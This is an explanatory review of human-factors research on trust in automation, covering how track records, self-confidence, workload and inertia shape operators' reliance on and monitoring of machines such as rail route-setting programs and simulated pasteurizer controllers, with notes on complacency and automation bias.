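# How performance history shapes trust in automation, and what it predicts for AI

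## What trust in automation means and how it is measured

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a machine that does part of their work. Human-factors researchers, who study how people and technical systems work together, have measured it since the late 1980s in simulated plants, cockpits and cars, and later in real workplaces. They ask how trust changes as a machine succeeds or fails, and how those changes affect how people use and check the machine. The same questions arise when people decide how much to leave to an AI system.

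On parts of Britain's rail network, for example, a program called Automated Route Setting chooses each train's path through a section of track, using the timetable and a set of rules for ranking late trains. A signaller watches the screens. When two delayed trains approach the same junction, the program does not display which one it will send through first, so the signaller has to predict its choice from experience and decide whether to step in before it acts. The signaller can set a route by hand ahead of the program, disable it over one stretch of track, or turn it off altogether. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced signallers at four centres for 90 minutes each and compared their activity with the trust they reported. Signallers seldom turn the program off outside extreme disruption, but they often intervene briefly to force or block a decision.

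Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) gives the usual definition of trust, which is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving the junction to the route-setting program. Monitoring is watching the system, or checking its output, to catch its errors. Authority is what the system may do without a person approving each action. The route-setting program has authority over ordinary timetabled trains, and a signaller can withdraw it for part of the track. Reliability is the share of occasions on which the system performs correctly. Counting breakdowns is not enough to measure it because, as Balfe and colleagues point out, a system can run for years without breaking down and still make poor decisions. Self-confidence is the operator's belief that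 they could do the task well by hand.

Trust and reliance usually go together, but Lee and See argue that they should be kept distinct. Drawing on social psychology, they describe a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, for example, but have no time to switch it on. Operators may also rely on a machine without much reason to trust it, which makes it harder to infer trust from behaviour. Balfe and colleagues recount experiments in which operators of a simulated plant handed control to an unreliable automatic system during faults because they could no longer manage the plant by hand.

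Self-confidence explains part of the gap, since people compare the machine with themselves. In one study of a car navigation aid that Lee and See review, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. The comparison can also be unfair. In another experiment, the automated system was based on the participants' own behaviour so that it performed exactly as well as they did, but they still had more confidence in themselves.

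Calibration is how closely trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See also ask whether trust changes enough when capability changes, which they call resolution, and whether people trust the right function at the right time, which they call specificity. A signaller with highly specific trust would leave punctual trains to the program and watch it closely once delays began to disrupt the timetable.

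### What a track record is evidence of

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and has done, including how reliably it does it. Process is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for and whether the operator is using it within that intent. Purpose corresponds loosely to benevolence in trust between people. A pump controller has no intentions toward anyone, but its designers had aims that the operator can know.

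A track record is direct evidence only of performance. A signaller who has watched the program route trains well for a year knows how often it succeeds under that year's conditions. To conclude that its rules for late trains are sound, the signaller has to infer process from performance, and a record from normal running doesn't show how those rules would work in an unfamiliar disruption. Concluding that the designers wanted what the signaller wants takes a further inference, about purpose. Lee and See think that people draw such inferences in both directions, so that knowing a system's purpose can also raise expectations of its performance. They add that trust based on only one of the three tends to be fragile, but much of their support for this comes from research on trust between people, so for machines it is better read as a plausible hypothesis.

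### Muir's sequence and its replication

Muir's papers of 1987 and 1994 applied theories of trust between people to machines. She expected trust to develop in stages, which she took from a theory of close personal relationships, according to Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Trust would rest first on predictability, the consistency of the machine's actions, then on dependability, meaning that the operator could rely on the machine as a whole, and finally on faith, the expectation that the machine will cope with future situations for which its past behaviour provides no evidence. These stages roughly correspond to Lee and See's grounds, and the questionnaire that Muir and her colleague Moray used included a separate question on each stage.

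| Muir's term | Lee and See's ground | What the questionnaire asked about a pump |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Performance | How well the operator can predict its behaviour from moment to moment |
| Dependability | Process | How far the operator can count on it to do its job |
| Faith | Purpose | How well it will cope with other states of the plant in future |

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested the idea on a simulated milk pasteurization plant, where operators could run a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust early on, followed by dependability and finally predictability, the reverse of the expected order. Lee and See offer a sensible explanation, which is that the operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they had seen much of it in action. On this view, the three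 are kinds of information, and people base their trust on whichever kind they have at the time.

In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) replicated the experiment with a software rebuild of the plant and the original procedure, and found instead that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. According to Jieun Lee's thesis, operators' ratings of dependability after their first experience of automatic control explained 90% of the variance in overall trust, compared with 45% for faith and 42% for predictability.

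How much weight this can bear is another matter. Lee recruited twelve male students at a Japanese university and dropped three from the analysis because their simulated plants had crashed. Nine people are very few for separating three ratings that tend to rise and fall together, and at two of the four points of measurement the overlap between predictability and dependability was large enough that Lee had to run separate regressions. There is also a problem with the wording. Being able to count on a pump to do its job is close to a paraphrase of trusting it, so some of the correlation may come from asking nearly the same thing twice. (Muir and Moray asked the same questions, though, so the wording cannot explain why the two studies disagree.)

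Lee suspects that the public has changed. The students had grown up with far more automation, and they left the pump in automatic mode 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in the original study. Lee may be right, but culture and details of the rebuilt simulation, such as a lower default pump rate, are also possible explanations. Outside the laboratory, Balfe and colleagues found that yet another dimension, understanding of the automation, was the strongest among signallers. This may be because signalling has to be highly reliable in any case, which leaves signallers less room to differ over performance. Together, the studies give little support to a fixed order of stages, and none is large enough to establish a new one.

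### Use, misuse and the degree of automation

Researchers describe what people do with automation using terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Use is voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to miss its failures or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, commonly after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people who must work with it.

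Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Overtrust tends to produce misuse and distrust tends to produce disuse, but not always, for the reasons above.

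Applying these labels means judging whether the operator was right, which depends on what the machine would have done if left alone. Balfe and colleagues class a signaller's brief interventions as disuse, but the signaller was right to step in if the program was about to hold the wrong train. Similarly, complacency means monitoring a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, so an observer needs to know both before calling anyone complacent.

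The degree of automation is how much of a task the system does. Lee and See use a scheme with four types, in order: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A display that marks possible targets for a human observer belongs near the beginning of this sequence, and a pump controller belongs at the end. Degree differs from authority, because a program might be able to choose and carry out an action but still need a person's approval each time.

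The type of automation also determines what an operator can learn about it. An operator who ignores the target display can still see whether its marks were correct, but one who switches a pump to manual control can no longer see how the automatic controller would have performed. Trust and reliance therefore affect each other. An operator who distrusts the controller does not use it, and so gets no new evidence that might restore trust. This can also magnify small initial differences in trust, when one person tries the controller and another, who is only slightly more wary, does not.

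### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) divides the ways of measuring it into self-report, behavioural and physiological measures.

The simplest self-report is a single rating after each trial. In the main experiment of the pasteurizer replication, each operator marked a 100-millimetre line after each of 36 runs to show how far they trusted the pump. A single rating is quick and repeatable, but a person who marks 80 may be thinking of the pump's past accuracy, its design or its likely behaviour next week. The full Muir and Moray questionnaire is meant to separate these by asking about competence, responsibility, predictability and other qualities, but it interrupts operators more and the answers overlap heavily.

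The most widely used questionnaire is the 12-item scale from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). People rate statements such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive" from 1 to 7. But expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) noted that the developers had tested single words, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements made from them. *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) also found that the original form is skewed towards positive ratings, which is an important problem for anyone trying to detect overtrust.

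*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) later provided better evidence for the scale. It tested the scale on two samples of 270 Americans who had read short descriptions of AI applications, including a self-driving car. Scores clearly distinguished systems that performed well from those that performed badly, and they predicted whether people intended to use the systems. However, participants only read about the systems, and people who intend to use a system may not end up using it. The trust and distrust items also formed two separate factors, so averaging all twelve items into one score may hide that someone is both confident and wary.

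Behavioural measures replace the questionnaire with a record of what operators do, such as how long they leave a controller in automatic mode or how often they take over. Muir and Moray reported a high correlation between trust and use. In Lee's replication, the correlation between trust and time in automatic mode was much weaker, at 0.31, so trust explained about a tenth of the variance. This is partly because, of the nine operators in the analysis, three ran the pump only by hand and three only in automatic mode. The time these six spent in automatic mode stayed the same however much their trust ratings changed.

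*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites an experiment with a conversational bot that found a similar gap between reported trust and actual use, large enough that the experimenters called it a "trust reliance paradox". *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can both decide to rely on a system when only one of them thinks it is trustworthy.

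Another behavioural measure of trust is how often an operator checks the raw data instead of accepting the automation's output. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. But monitoring also varies for reasons other than trust. In a pilot study, Balfe and colleagues distinguished five levels of monitoring by posture and gaze. The most intense, with the signaller sitting up and a hand on the trackerball, was very common when the signaller had already decided to intervene and was waiting for the right moment. A drop in checking may also mean only that the operator has to attend to another task. Physiological signals such as heart rate or brain activity can be recorded continuously, but *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* notes that they usually require special hardware.

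A questionnaire given only once, at the end of a task, cannot show how trust changed along the way. Researchers typically give the Jian scale only at the end of a task or block of trials, because answering twelve items interrupts the work. An operator whose trust never changed could then give the same answers as one whose trust collapsed and recovered. The Australian team made a three-item version for this reason. In Lee's run-by-run ratings, trust changed even when the pump responded accurately. Average trust rose from 77.5 to 81.8 out of 100 between the first run and the second, and it was 81.7 after the fourth. A single rating at the end would not have shown that practically all of the rise had come by the second run.

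## How trust grows with successes and turns into use

The classic run-by-run record of trust comes from an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Their operators ran a simulated pasteurization plant much like Muir and Moray's, with two pumps and a heater that could each be set by hand or left to an automatic controller. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, report that each operator completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial. The experimenters introduced faults on trials 26 and 40 that made the pump respond inaccurately.

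Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped a long way after each fault. In his doctoral thesis on the plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), John Lee found that the effects of both transient and continuous faults spread over several trials, though the continuous faults themselves probably lasted beyond the trial in which they began. The equation Lee and Moray fitted to the ratings therefore includes the operator's previous rating, along with the plant's output and the occurrence of faults.

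The slow rise in trust is harder to interpret than the drops. Operators were still learning to run the plant during those trials, and a better-run plant produces more. Since output helps predict trust in Lee and Moray's equation, some of the rise may reflect the operators' improvement rather than anything about the pump.

Some successes also raise trust more than others. In their own experiment, Yang and colleagues showed 75 people a series of pictures. In each of 40 trials, people then picked which of two pictures they had seen, first alone and again after a recommendation from an automated aid. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person had first picked the wrong picture. People seem to credit an aid partly for what it adds to their own performance, so two people who see the same run of successes can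 end up trusting it to different degrees.

### Where trust starts and where it levels off

Operators rated their trust only after a run, so it is hard to know how much they had before they touched the plant. The closest figure comes from the pasteurizer replication, where Jieun Lee's students gave an average rating of 77.5 out of 100 after the first run. Lee and colleagues had already trained the students, so this is not a true starting value. But it was close to the level of about 82 at which trust then settled, so most of the students' trust was in place before the main experiment had given them much of a track record.

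People also differ in their general attitudes towards automation. John Lee found that some operators consistently used the automatic controllers more than their ratings would predict and others less, and that these biases corresponded to their general attitudes. Similarly, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found that among 17 American military aviators, those more inclined to trust technology in general reported more trust in the particular system they had used, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

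Operators may start out preferring automation. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, built a computer model of operators in a later version of the plant, which pasteurized orange juice. They gave the simulated operators an initial preference for automatic control because people in two earlier experiments had tended to prefer it. The model is weak evidence of how strong that preference is, because in the one condition where they compared different starting points, it explained 79% of the variance in people's behaviour with the preference and 77% without it.

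There is better evidence that growth in trust levels off, at least over the length of an experiment. Yang and colleagues describe stabilization as a general property of trust, in which an average person's trust settles over repeated interactions with the same automation. Muir and Moray likewise found that trust changed very little with experience, with a few exceptions.

Part of this may be due to the rating scale. An operator who marks 9 out of 10 has almost no room to report further growth, even if they would now leave the pump alone for an hour instead of the five minutes they would have allowed last week. The experiments were also short, with a few dozen trials, and the machines in them eventually made mistakes. They therefore don't show whether trust in a machine that kept succeeding for years would stay at 82 or keep rising slowly.

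### Trust against self-confidence

An operator who rates their trust in a pump controller at 7 out of 10 might use it constantly or never, depending on how well they think they can run the pump by hand. In a second study, published in 1994, Lee and Moray had operators rate both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Gao and Lee report that operators were more likely to choose full automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and full manual control when the reverse was true. Operators seldom used the automation for only part of a trial.

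An S-shaped curve describes this kind of choice better than a straight line. Gao and Lee give the formula

$$y = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-s(x - b)}}$$

where *x* is trust minus self-confidence and *y* is the percentage chance that the operator uses automatic control. The number *s* sets how steep the curve is, and *b* shifts it towards one mode or the other. Their values are 5.13 for *s* and −0.09 for *b*. The negative *b* means a slight lean towards automation, so an operator whose trust and self-confidence are equal has about a 61% chance of using it.

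Suppose two operators have watched the same pump succeed and fail on the same occasions, and both now trust it at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first doubts their own skill and rates their self-confidence at 0.4, while the second, who is sure of their skill, rates theirs at 0.9. For the first operator, the exponent is −5.13 × (0.3 + 0.09), or about −2, which gives an 88% chance of automatic control. The last column of the table shows the effect of further successes that raise both operators' trust to 0.8.

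| Operator | Trust | Self-confidence | Difference | Chance of automatic control | Chance if trust rises to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts own skill | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 88% | 93% |
| Sure of own skill | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 36% | 49% |

The operator who doubts their own skill therefore uses the automation far more than the confident operator does after the same record. But the additional successes change the confident operator's behaviour nearly three times as much, because this operator is near the point where trust and self-confidence balance and the curve is steepest, while the doubtful operator was already using the automation most of the time. These percentages illustrate the shape of the relationship and are not forecasts, since Gao and Lee fitted the two numbers to the output of their simulation, which they had matched to people's behaviour.

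In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), people carried out two warehouse management tasks at once, with automation they could turn on or off. As with the pasteurizer, people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more.

Patton cites a 1995 study by Riley in which people's self-confidence influenced how much they used the automation but was a poor guide to their competence. The study found no correlation between how accurately people did a task by hand and how much they used the automation. An operator can therefore hand over a task, or keep it, because they misjudge their own ability.

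Gao and Lee's simulation suggests how an unjustified doubt might last. In the orange juice plant every trial began under automatic control, so even a sceptical operator saw how well the automation worked. Operators could find out how well they ran the plant by hand only if they switched the automation off. Simulated operators who started with a low opinion of the automation behaved much like the others, because they soon had evidence against it. A low opinion of their own manual skill had a much larger effect on what they did, since they left the plant on automatic and didn't collect the evidence that would have corrected them. (Over a longer period the doubt could even become justified, if the skill fades from lack of practice.)

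Letting people do a task by hand before they use the automation might help, then, but the evidence is mixed. Patton cites an experiment by Moray and colleagues in which operators who started with manual control had more confidence in themselves, which should make them less inclined to use automation. She also cites one by de Vries and colleagues in which people who started with the automation ended up with lower trust relative to their self-confidence, which suggests that starting by hand would lead to more use. The order seems to matter, but these two results don't show which order leads to more use.

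### Inertia

Lee and Moray found in 1994 that operators' choice between automatic and manual control depended on trust, self-confidence and individual bias, and also on what they had been doing before. Operators don't reconsider the choice from scratch on every trial.

Gao and Lee represent this with a threshold. A simulated operator switches from automatic to manual control only when self-confidence exceeds trust by more than 0.27, and switches back only when trust exceeds self-confidence by more than 0.27. Within that range, the operator stays in the current mode. The confident operator in the table, with a difference of −0.2, would therefore stay in either mode, so two operators with identical ratings can be using different modes.

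Gao and Lee compared the model with the behaviour of 24 people who had run the orange juice plant, and it explained between 74% and 79% of the variance in the experiment's four conditions. Without a threshold, the simulated operators kept swapping between modes within a trial, which people hardly ever did, and the fit fell to 6% in the condition they tested. With a threshold of 0.7, the simulated operators never changed their first choice, and the fit was 4%. Gao and Lee chose the threshold and other settings partly by searching for a good match to the same data, so the high figures show that the model can reproduce the pattern but are not an independent test of it. The poor fits at the two extremes are more informative, because simulated operators who have no inertia or never change their minds can't easily reproduce this behaviour.

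Inertia can be dangerous. Another paper on the pasteurizer, *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), looked at what operators did before severe accidents. When a disturbance made the plant difficult to control by hand, very few switched to automatic control, and the rest persisted with manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. Engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than giving a manual command, so the effort of typing can't explain this. When a fault made automatic control impossible, operators did switch to manual. Lee and Moray conclude that people have a bias towards persisting with manual control. But the two situations aren't quite equivalent, since an operator whose automation has stopped working has no alternative, while one who is struggling by hand can still hope to recover.

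The operators in the orange juice plant tended to favor automation instead. Their trials always began in automatic mode, so they may have stayed in it out of inertia. If so, the starting mode may affect whether people use automation about as much as their opinion of the machine does.

Patton's review of research finds that people who can choose how much of a task to automate tend to pick one setting and stay with it, though practice seems to make them switch more often. In a 1995 study by Harris and colleagues, which Patton cites, participants with seven hours of training changed settings more often than newcomers did. Patton's explanation is that switching took the trained participants less mental effort.

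### Workload, risk and the cost of checking

Whether people use automation also depends on things other than how good they think it is. Wickens, a psychologist who has studied aviation automation for decades, points out in the slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* that people ignore automation they trust if they enjoy doing the task themselves. They use automation they distrust when they are overloaded or an employer requires it.

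The evidence on workload is mixed. Patton finds that people usually rely on automation more as their tasks become harder, but a few studies found the opposite. In her warehouse experiment, making the task harder changed neither people's self-confidence nor their use of the automation. In a second experiment, people had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed only between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third experiment, with the same ships, how demanding people felt the task to be affected how much they used the automation. This helps explain the earlier results, because people have little reason to change what they are doing if they don't notice the extra difficulty or if it doesn't make them doubt themselves.

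Ranes and colleagues had aviators work on four flight-related tasks at once in a simulator. The aviators could turn automation on themselves or do so when the system prompted them, and the study found that these two kinds of use had different causes. Aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high. They turned automation on unprompted mostly in two tasks that needed continual adjustment, tracking a target and managing resources. Task scores were about 1 point higher for every additional 10% of the time that automation was on, but the aviators didn't feel any less busy.

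*The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, a review of a small literature, reports that whether people act on their trust in automation also depends on whether risk is present and how risky they think their situation is. In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurizer, the worst possible outcome was a spoiled batch of juice that didn't exist. How much their participants used the automation is therefore a poor guide to how much people would use a system that could injure someone, even if people compare trust with self-confidence the same way in both cases.

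How people use automation may also depend on how much effort it takes to check. An operator who can verify a machine's output at a glance loses little by doing so, but one who has to open another screen and work through the figures may prefer to accept the output or do the whole task by hand. In the eye-tracking studies that Patton reviews, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. She set aside a study in which 45 people had to click to reveal additional information before they accepted or rejected a suggestion. In that study, people with more trust revealed the information more often, with a correlation of 0.35. This is only one study, but it suggests that the relationship between trust and checking may change when checking takes effort.

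Parasuraman and Riley concluded in *Humans and Automation* (1997) that trust, workload and risk all influence people's use of automation, but that use is hard to predict because these factors interact and people differ greatly.

### Using an aid that no longer helps

This matters mostly because people keep using automation after it starts doing more harm than good. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments to estimate where that point lies. Yang and colleagues summarize the result as a 70% reliability threshold, above which automation improves performance and below which using it may harm it.

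But the threshold depends on how accurate a person is without the aid. Simply following an aid that is right 80% of the time will worsen the results of someone who is right 90% of the time on their own, and improve the results of someone who is right only 60% of the time. The 70% figure is an average over the tasks and people that experimenters happened to study.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect...* describes how people rely on an aid less as it becomes less reliable, and puts the threshold at about 75% reliability. Below that, people may keep relying on the aid even when they would do better to ignore it. High workload is one plausible reason, since someone with no attention to spare may take poor advice over none.

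People often use reliable automation too little. Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues (2021) had people steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with a decision aid that was right 87% of the time. Participants trusted and relied on the aid less than its reliability warranted. In earlier work, people had been reluctant to follow the aid when it contradicted the navigation rules they had learned, and they followed it more once the experimenters built those rules into its recommendations. So people do respond to an aid's reliability, but less than they should, and they are also slow to abandon bad aids.

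### How far ratings predict use

All of this weakens the link between what people say about a machine and what they do with it. Patton collected the published correlations between people's trust ratings and their reliance, which she calls dependence. The weighted average was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in reliance. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest comes from a paper by Muir and Moray that also produced a correlation of −0.16, and each is based on six operators. The three correlations from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment are all slightly negative.

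Wickens also says that the correlation between trust and reliance is often low, and cites Pharmer and colleagues, who found that the two diverged. But Patton's table lists a correlation of 0.45 for their study, which is one of the higher values and would account for about a fifth of the variance. The evidence for a weak link is therefore the average over many studies, which combines quite different tasks and measures.

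Patton's result seems to conflict with John Lee's thesis because the two measure different things. Patton's correlations show whether people who report more trust than others also use the automation more, while Lee modeled the same operators over time. An operator whose trust has fallen from 8 to 5 may well be about to switch to manual, even though another who always answers 5 has the automation on all day. In Lee's thesis, trust, self-confidence and individual biases together explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used each controller. The 1994 version of his model also included previous use, which helps greatly in predicting what people who rarely change modes will do.

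In most comparisons between people, everyone also used the same system, or systems of similar quality. These comparisons therefore leave out changes in the system itself, which are one of the main things that move trust and reliance together. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) separately analyzed experiments that varied reliability. Greater reliability increased both, but trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance.

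Rising trust ratings are therefore reasonable evidence that people will rely on a system more, but reliance will probably change less than the ratings do. The ratings are much worse at predicting who will rely on it most. Ranes and colleagues found that neither the aviators' general propensity to trust technology nor their trust in the particular system predicted how much they used it. With 17 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a modest relationship, but probably not a strong one. A better forecast would also need to account for how confident each person is in their own ability, how busy they are, and whether the automation is already switched on.

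## How a good record weakens monitoring

An operator who relies on a machine can still check it for errors, but checking becomes less rewarding the longer the machine works well. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a loop that could explain why people check less over time. Correct advice raises the operator's trust, so the operator puts less effort into checking. If this has no apparent bad consequences, the operator has saved effort and checks a little less the next time. Luedtke and Moebus had described a similar process in 2005 as "learned carelessness".

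How far the loop runs depends on how often the machine makes mistakes. If it is correct with probability *r* on each occasion, and errors are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* occasions is *r*ⁿ. Over 20 occasions, that is 12% for a machine that is right 90% of the time and 98% for one that is right 99.9% of the time. An operator who stops checking the first machine will probably soon have a reason to start again, while one who stops checking the second will almost certainly conclude that the checks were a waste of time. Some errors also have no visible effect until much later, so an operator who has stopped checking may still think nothing is wrong after the machine has failed.

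### Complacency in the laboratory

Thackray and Touchstone (1989) was one of the first experiments to look for complacency. People watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours, some of them with an aid that pointed out aircraft on course to conflict. The aid failed once early in the session and once late. People who had the aid were somewhat slower to respond to the first failure, but the experiment found no reliable evidence that they had become complacent.

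In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people did three tasks at once in a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, and they monitored the engines for malfunctions. An automatic routine detected most of the malfunctions, and participants had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share, either about 88% or little more than half. For others, it alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes.

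Participants caught 33% of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, monitoring the engines was the only task, and participants caught nearly all the failures whether or not reliability varied. This may explain Thackray and Touchstone's result, since people with only one display to watch have little reason to look away from it.

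The varying routine spent half its time at each level, so on average it failed about as often as the constant ones. Poor monitoring therefore wasn't simply the result of seeing fewer failures. Some of the people who monitored poorly had a routine that missed almost half of the malfunctions, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of a steady record than of an excellent one.

Other experiments looked more directly at the effect of how good the record was. May and colleagues (1993) found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still did worse than people who monitored without automation. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and tested whether they detected a single automation failure over three sessions. People who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it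 less effectively.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) also used a single failure, which came either early or late in a session. People were less likely to detect it when they had other tasks to do, and when it came late. The late failure followed a longer run of successes, so the loop could explain why people missed it more often. But people also get worse at detecting rare signals during any long watch, whether or not they trust a machine, and this could explain the difference too.

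Complacency may also depend on what people know about the automation. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) also found complacency with highly reliable automation, but it was less of a problem when participants had an explanation of the automation's behaviour. Someone who knows when the automation is likely to fail can focus their attention on those periods.

*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports an experiment in which reliability made little difference to monitoring. Its 96 participants monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They detected failures about equally well on all three, and eye tracking found that they divided their attention roughly equally. But each person saw all three displays at once and, as the paper suggests, may have formed a single opinion of the whole system. This could hide an effect that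 would appear if the whole system became more reliable.

The same people overlooked about 2.5 times as many of the automation's misses as of its false alarms. A false alarm gives the operator something to investigate, while a miss leaves the display looking normal. Operators who check only when a machine signals a problem will therefore catch many of its false alarms but few of its misses.

Drivers can also fail to step in when a system stops working. De Waard and colleagues (1999) put twenty people in a simulated car that controlled its own speed on an automated highway. When the system failed in an emergency, the drivers had to take over to avoid coming extremely close to the car in front, and only half of them did. With so few drivers, and none in real danger, the exact proportion means little, but failing to take over was clearly not rare.

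### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and explained complacency as a shift of attention that appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one. An operator who trusts the engine monitor looks more at the manual tracking task. On this account, the operator may still be working as hard as ever.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They argue that automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice or miss a problem that the system didn't report, depends on similar processes of attention, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. Training can still have an effect. In experiments by Bahner and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues describe, people were more inclined to accept an aid's diagnosis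 without proper checks if they had never seen the aid fail, for example during training.

A model of how operators divide their visual attention makes the argument more precise. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes how likely an operator is to look at a particular display as

$$P(\text{look}) = S - Ef + Ex + V$$

where *S* is how much the display stands out, *Ef* is the effort of moving the eyes to it, *Ex* is how much the operator expects to see something happen there, and *V* is the value of the task it serves. The sum is best read as a score for comparing displays. As a machine keeps succeeding, *Ex* falls for the display that would reveal its errors, and the operator looks there less often even if *V* is unchanged. Wickens notes that people rarely look at a display that seldom changes and lies off to one side, even when they consider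 it valuable. So an operator can neglect a safety display while sincerely believing that it is important.

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to the research on complacency, arguing that rarely checking a very reliable system may be the best strategy when the operator has other work. An operator who follows this strategy will sometimes miss a failure, so a missed failure is not enough to show complacency.

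Whether outputs are worth checking depends on how much time an error would take to fix. Suppose that a system makes one error in every 1,000 outputs, and that checking an output takes 30 seconds and always reveals an error. Checking everything would take a little over eight hours for each error caught. The operator should therefore check every output if an error takes a hundred hours to fix, but none if it takes one hour. An operator who rarely checks could be complacent in the first case but not in the second.

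The calculation also assumes that the operator knows the error rate, but a good record may be too short to establish it. A system that averages one failure per 100 cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. An operator who has mostly stopped checking is even less able to estimate the rate, because some of the apparent successes may be errors that nobody found. Moray and Inagaki are right that rare checks can be the best strategy, but an operator who learned to check rarely because nothing seemed to go wrong may not know whether rare checks are best for their own system.

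### Looking but not seeing

Manzey and colleagues tried to meet the objection by working out in advance what a full check would involve. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system ran by itself until a fault occurred, such as a valve leaking or sticking open. Then an alarm came on, and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. For each fault, the researchers listed the readings a student would need to identify it with certainty.

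Students had to click on a reading to see it for ten seconds, so the computer recorded every reading each student opened. Three groups of 14 also had an automated aid that diagnosed the fault. The aid was always correct in training, but the experimenters told the students that it wasn't perfect and warned them to check its diagnoses. In the experiment itself, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over three 40-minute blocks and then a wrong one.

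| Group | What the aid did | Students who got the last fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing | 1 of 14 |
| Analysis | Gave a diagnosis | 6 of 14 |
| Recommendation | Gave a diagnosis and listed the necessary actions | 7 of 14 |
| Implementation | Gave a diagnosis, listed the actions and carried them out once the student confirmed | 5 of 14 |

In each aided group, between 36% and 50% of the students made a commission error, meaning they acted on a wrong diagnosis despite available evidence against it. Nearly everyone without an aid identified the same fault correctly, so its difficulty can't explain these errors.

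Most of the students kept checking. They opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this stayed stable over the three blocks. They did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not strictly needed, which Manzey and colleagues interpret as the students learning to check more efficiently. Complacency showed more clearly in the checks that took the most work. To check for some faults, students had to intervene in the system and watch what happened, and those whose aid also carried out the repairs were more likely to skip this step.

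Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 7 hadn't opened all the readings they needed, but the other 11 had. These readings clearly contradicted the aid's diagnosis, and all the students had passed a test on identifying the faults. Manzey and colleagues suggest that many of these students looked at the readings without taking them in, which they call "looking but not seeing". They compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

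Their evidence is how long the students spent on each reading. Those who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. The two groups had spent about the same time per reading while the aid was correct, so those earlier times did not predict who would miss the error.

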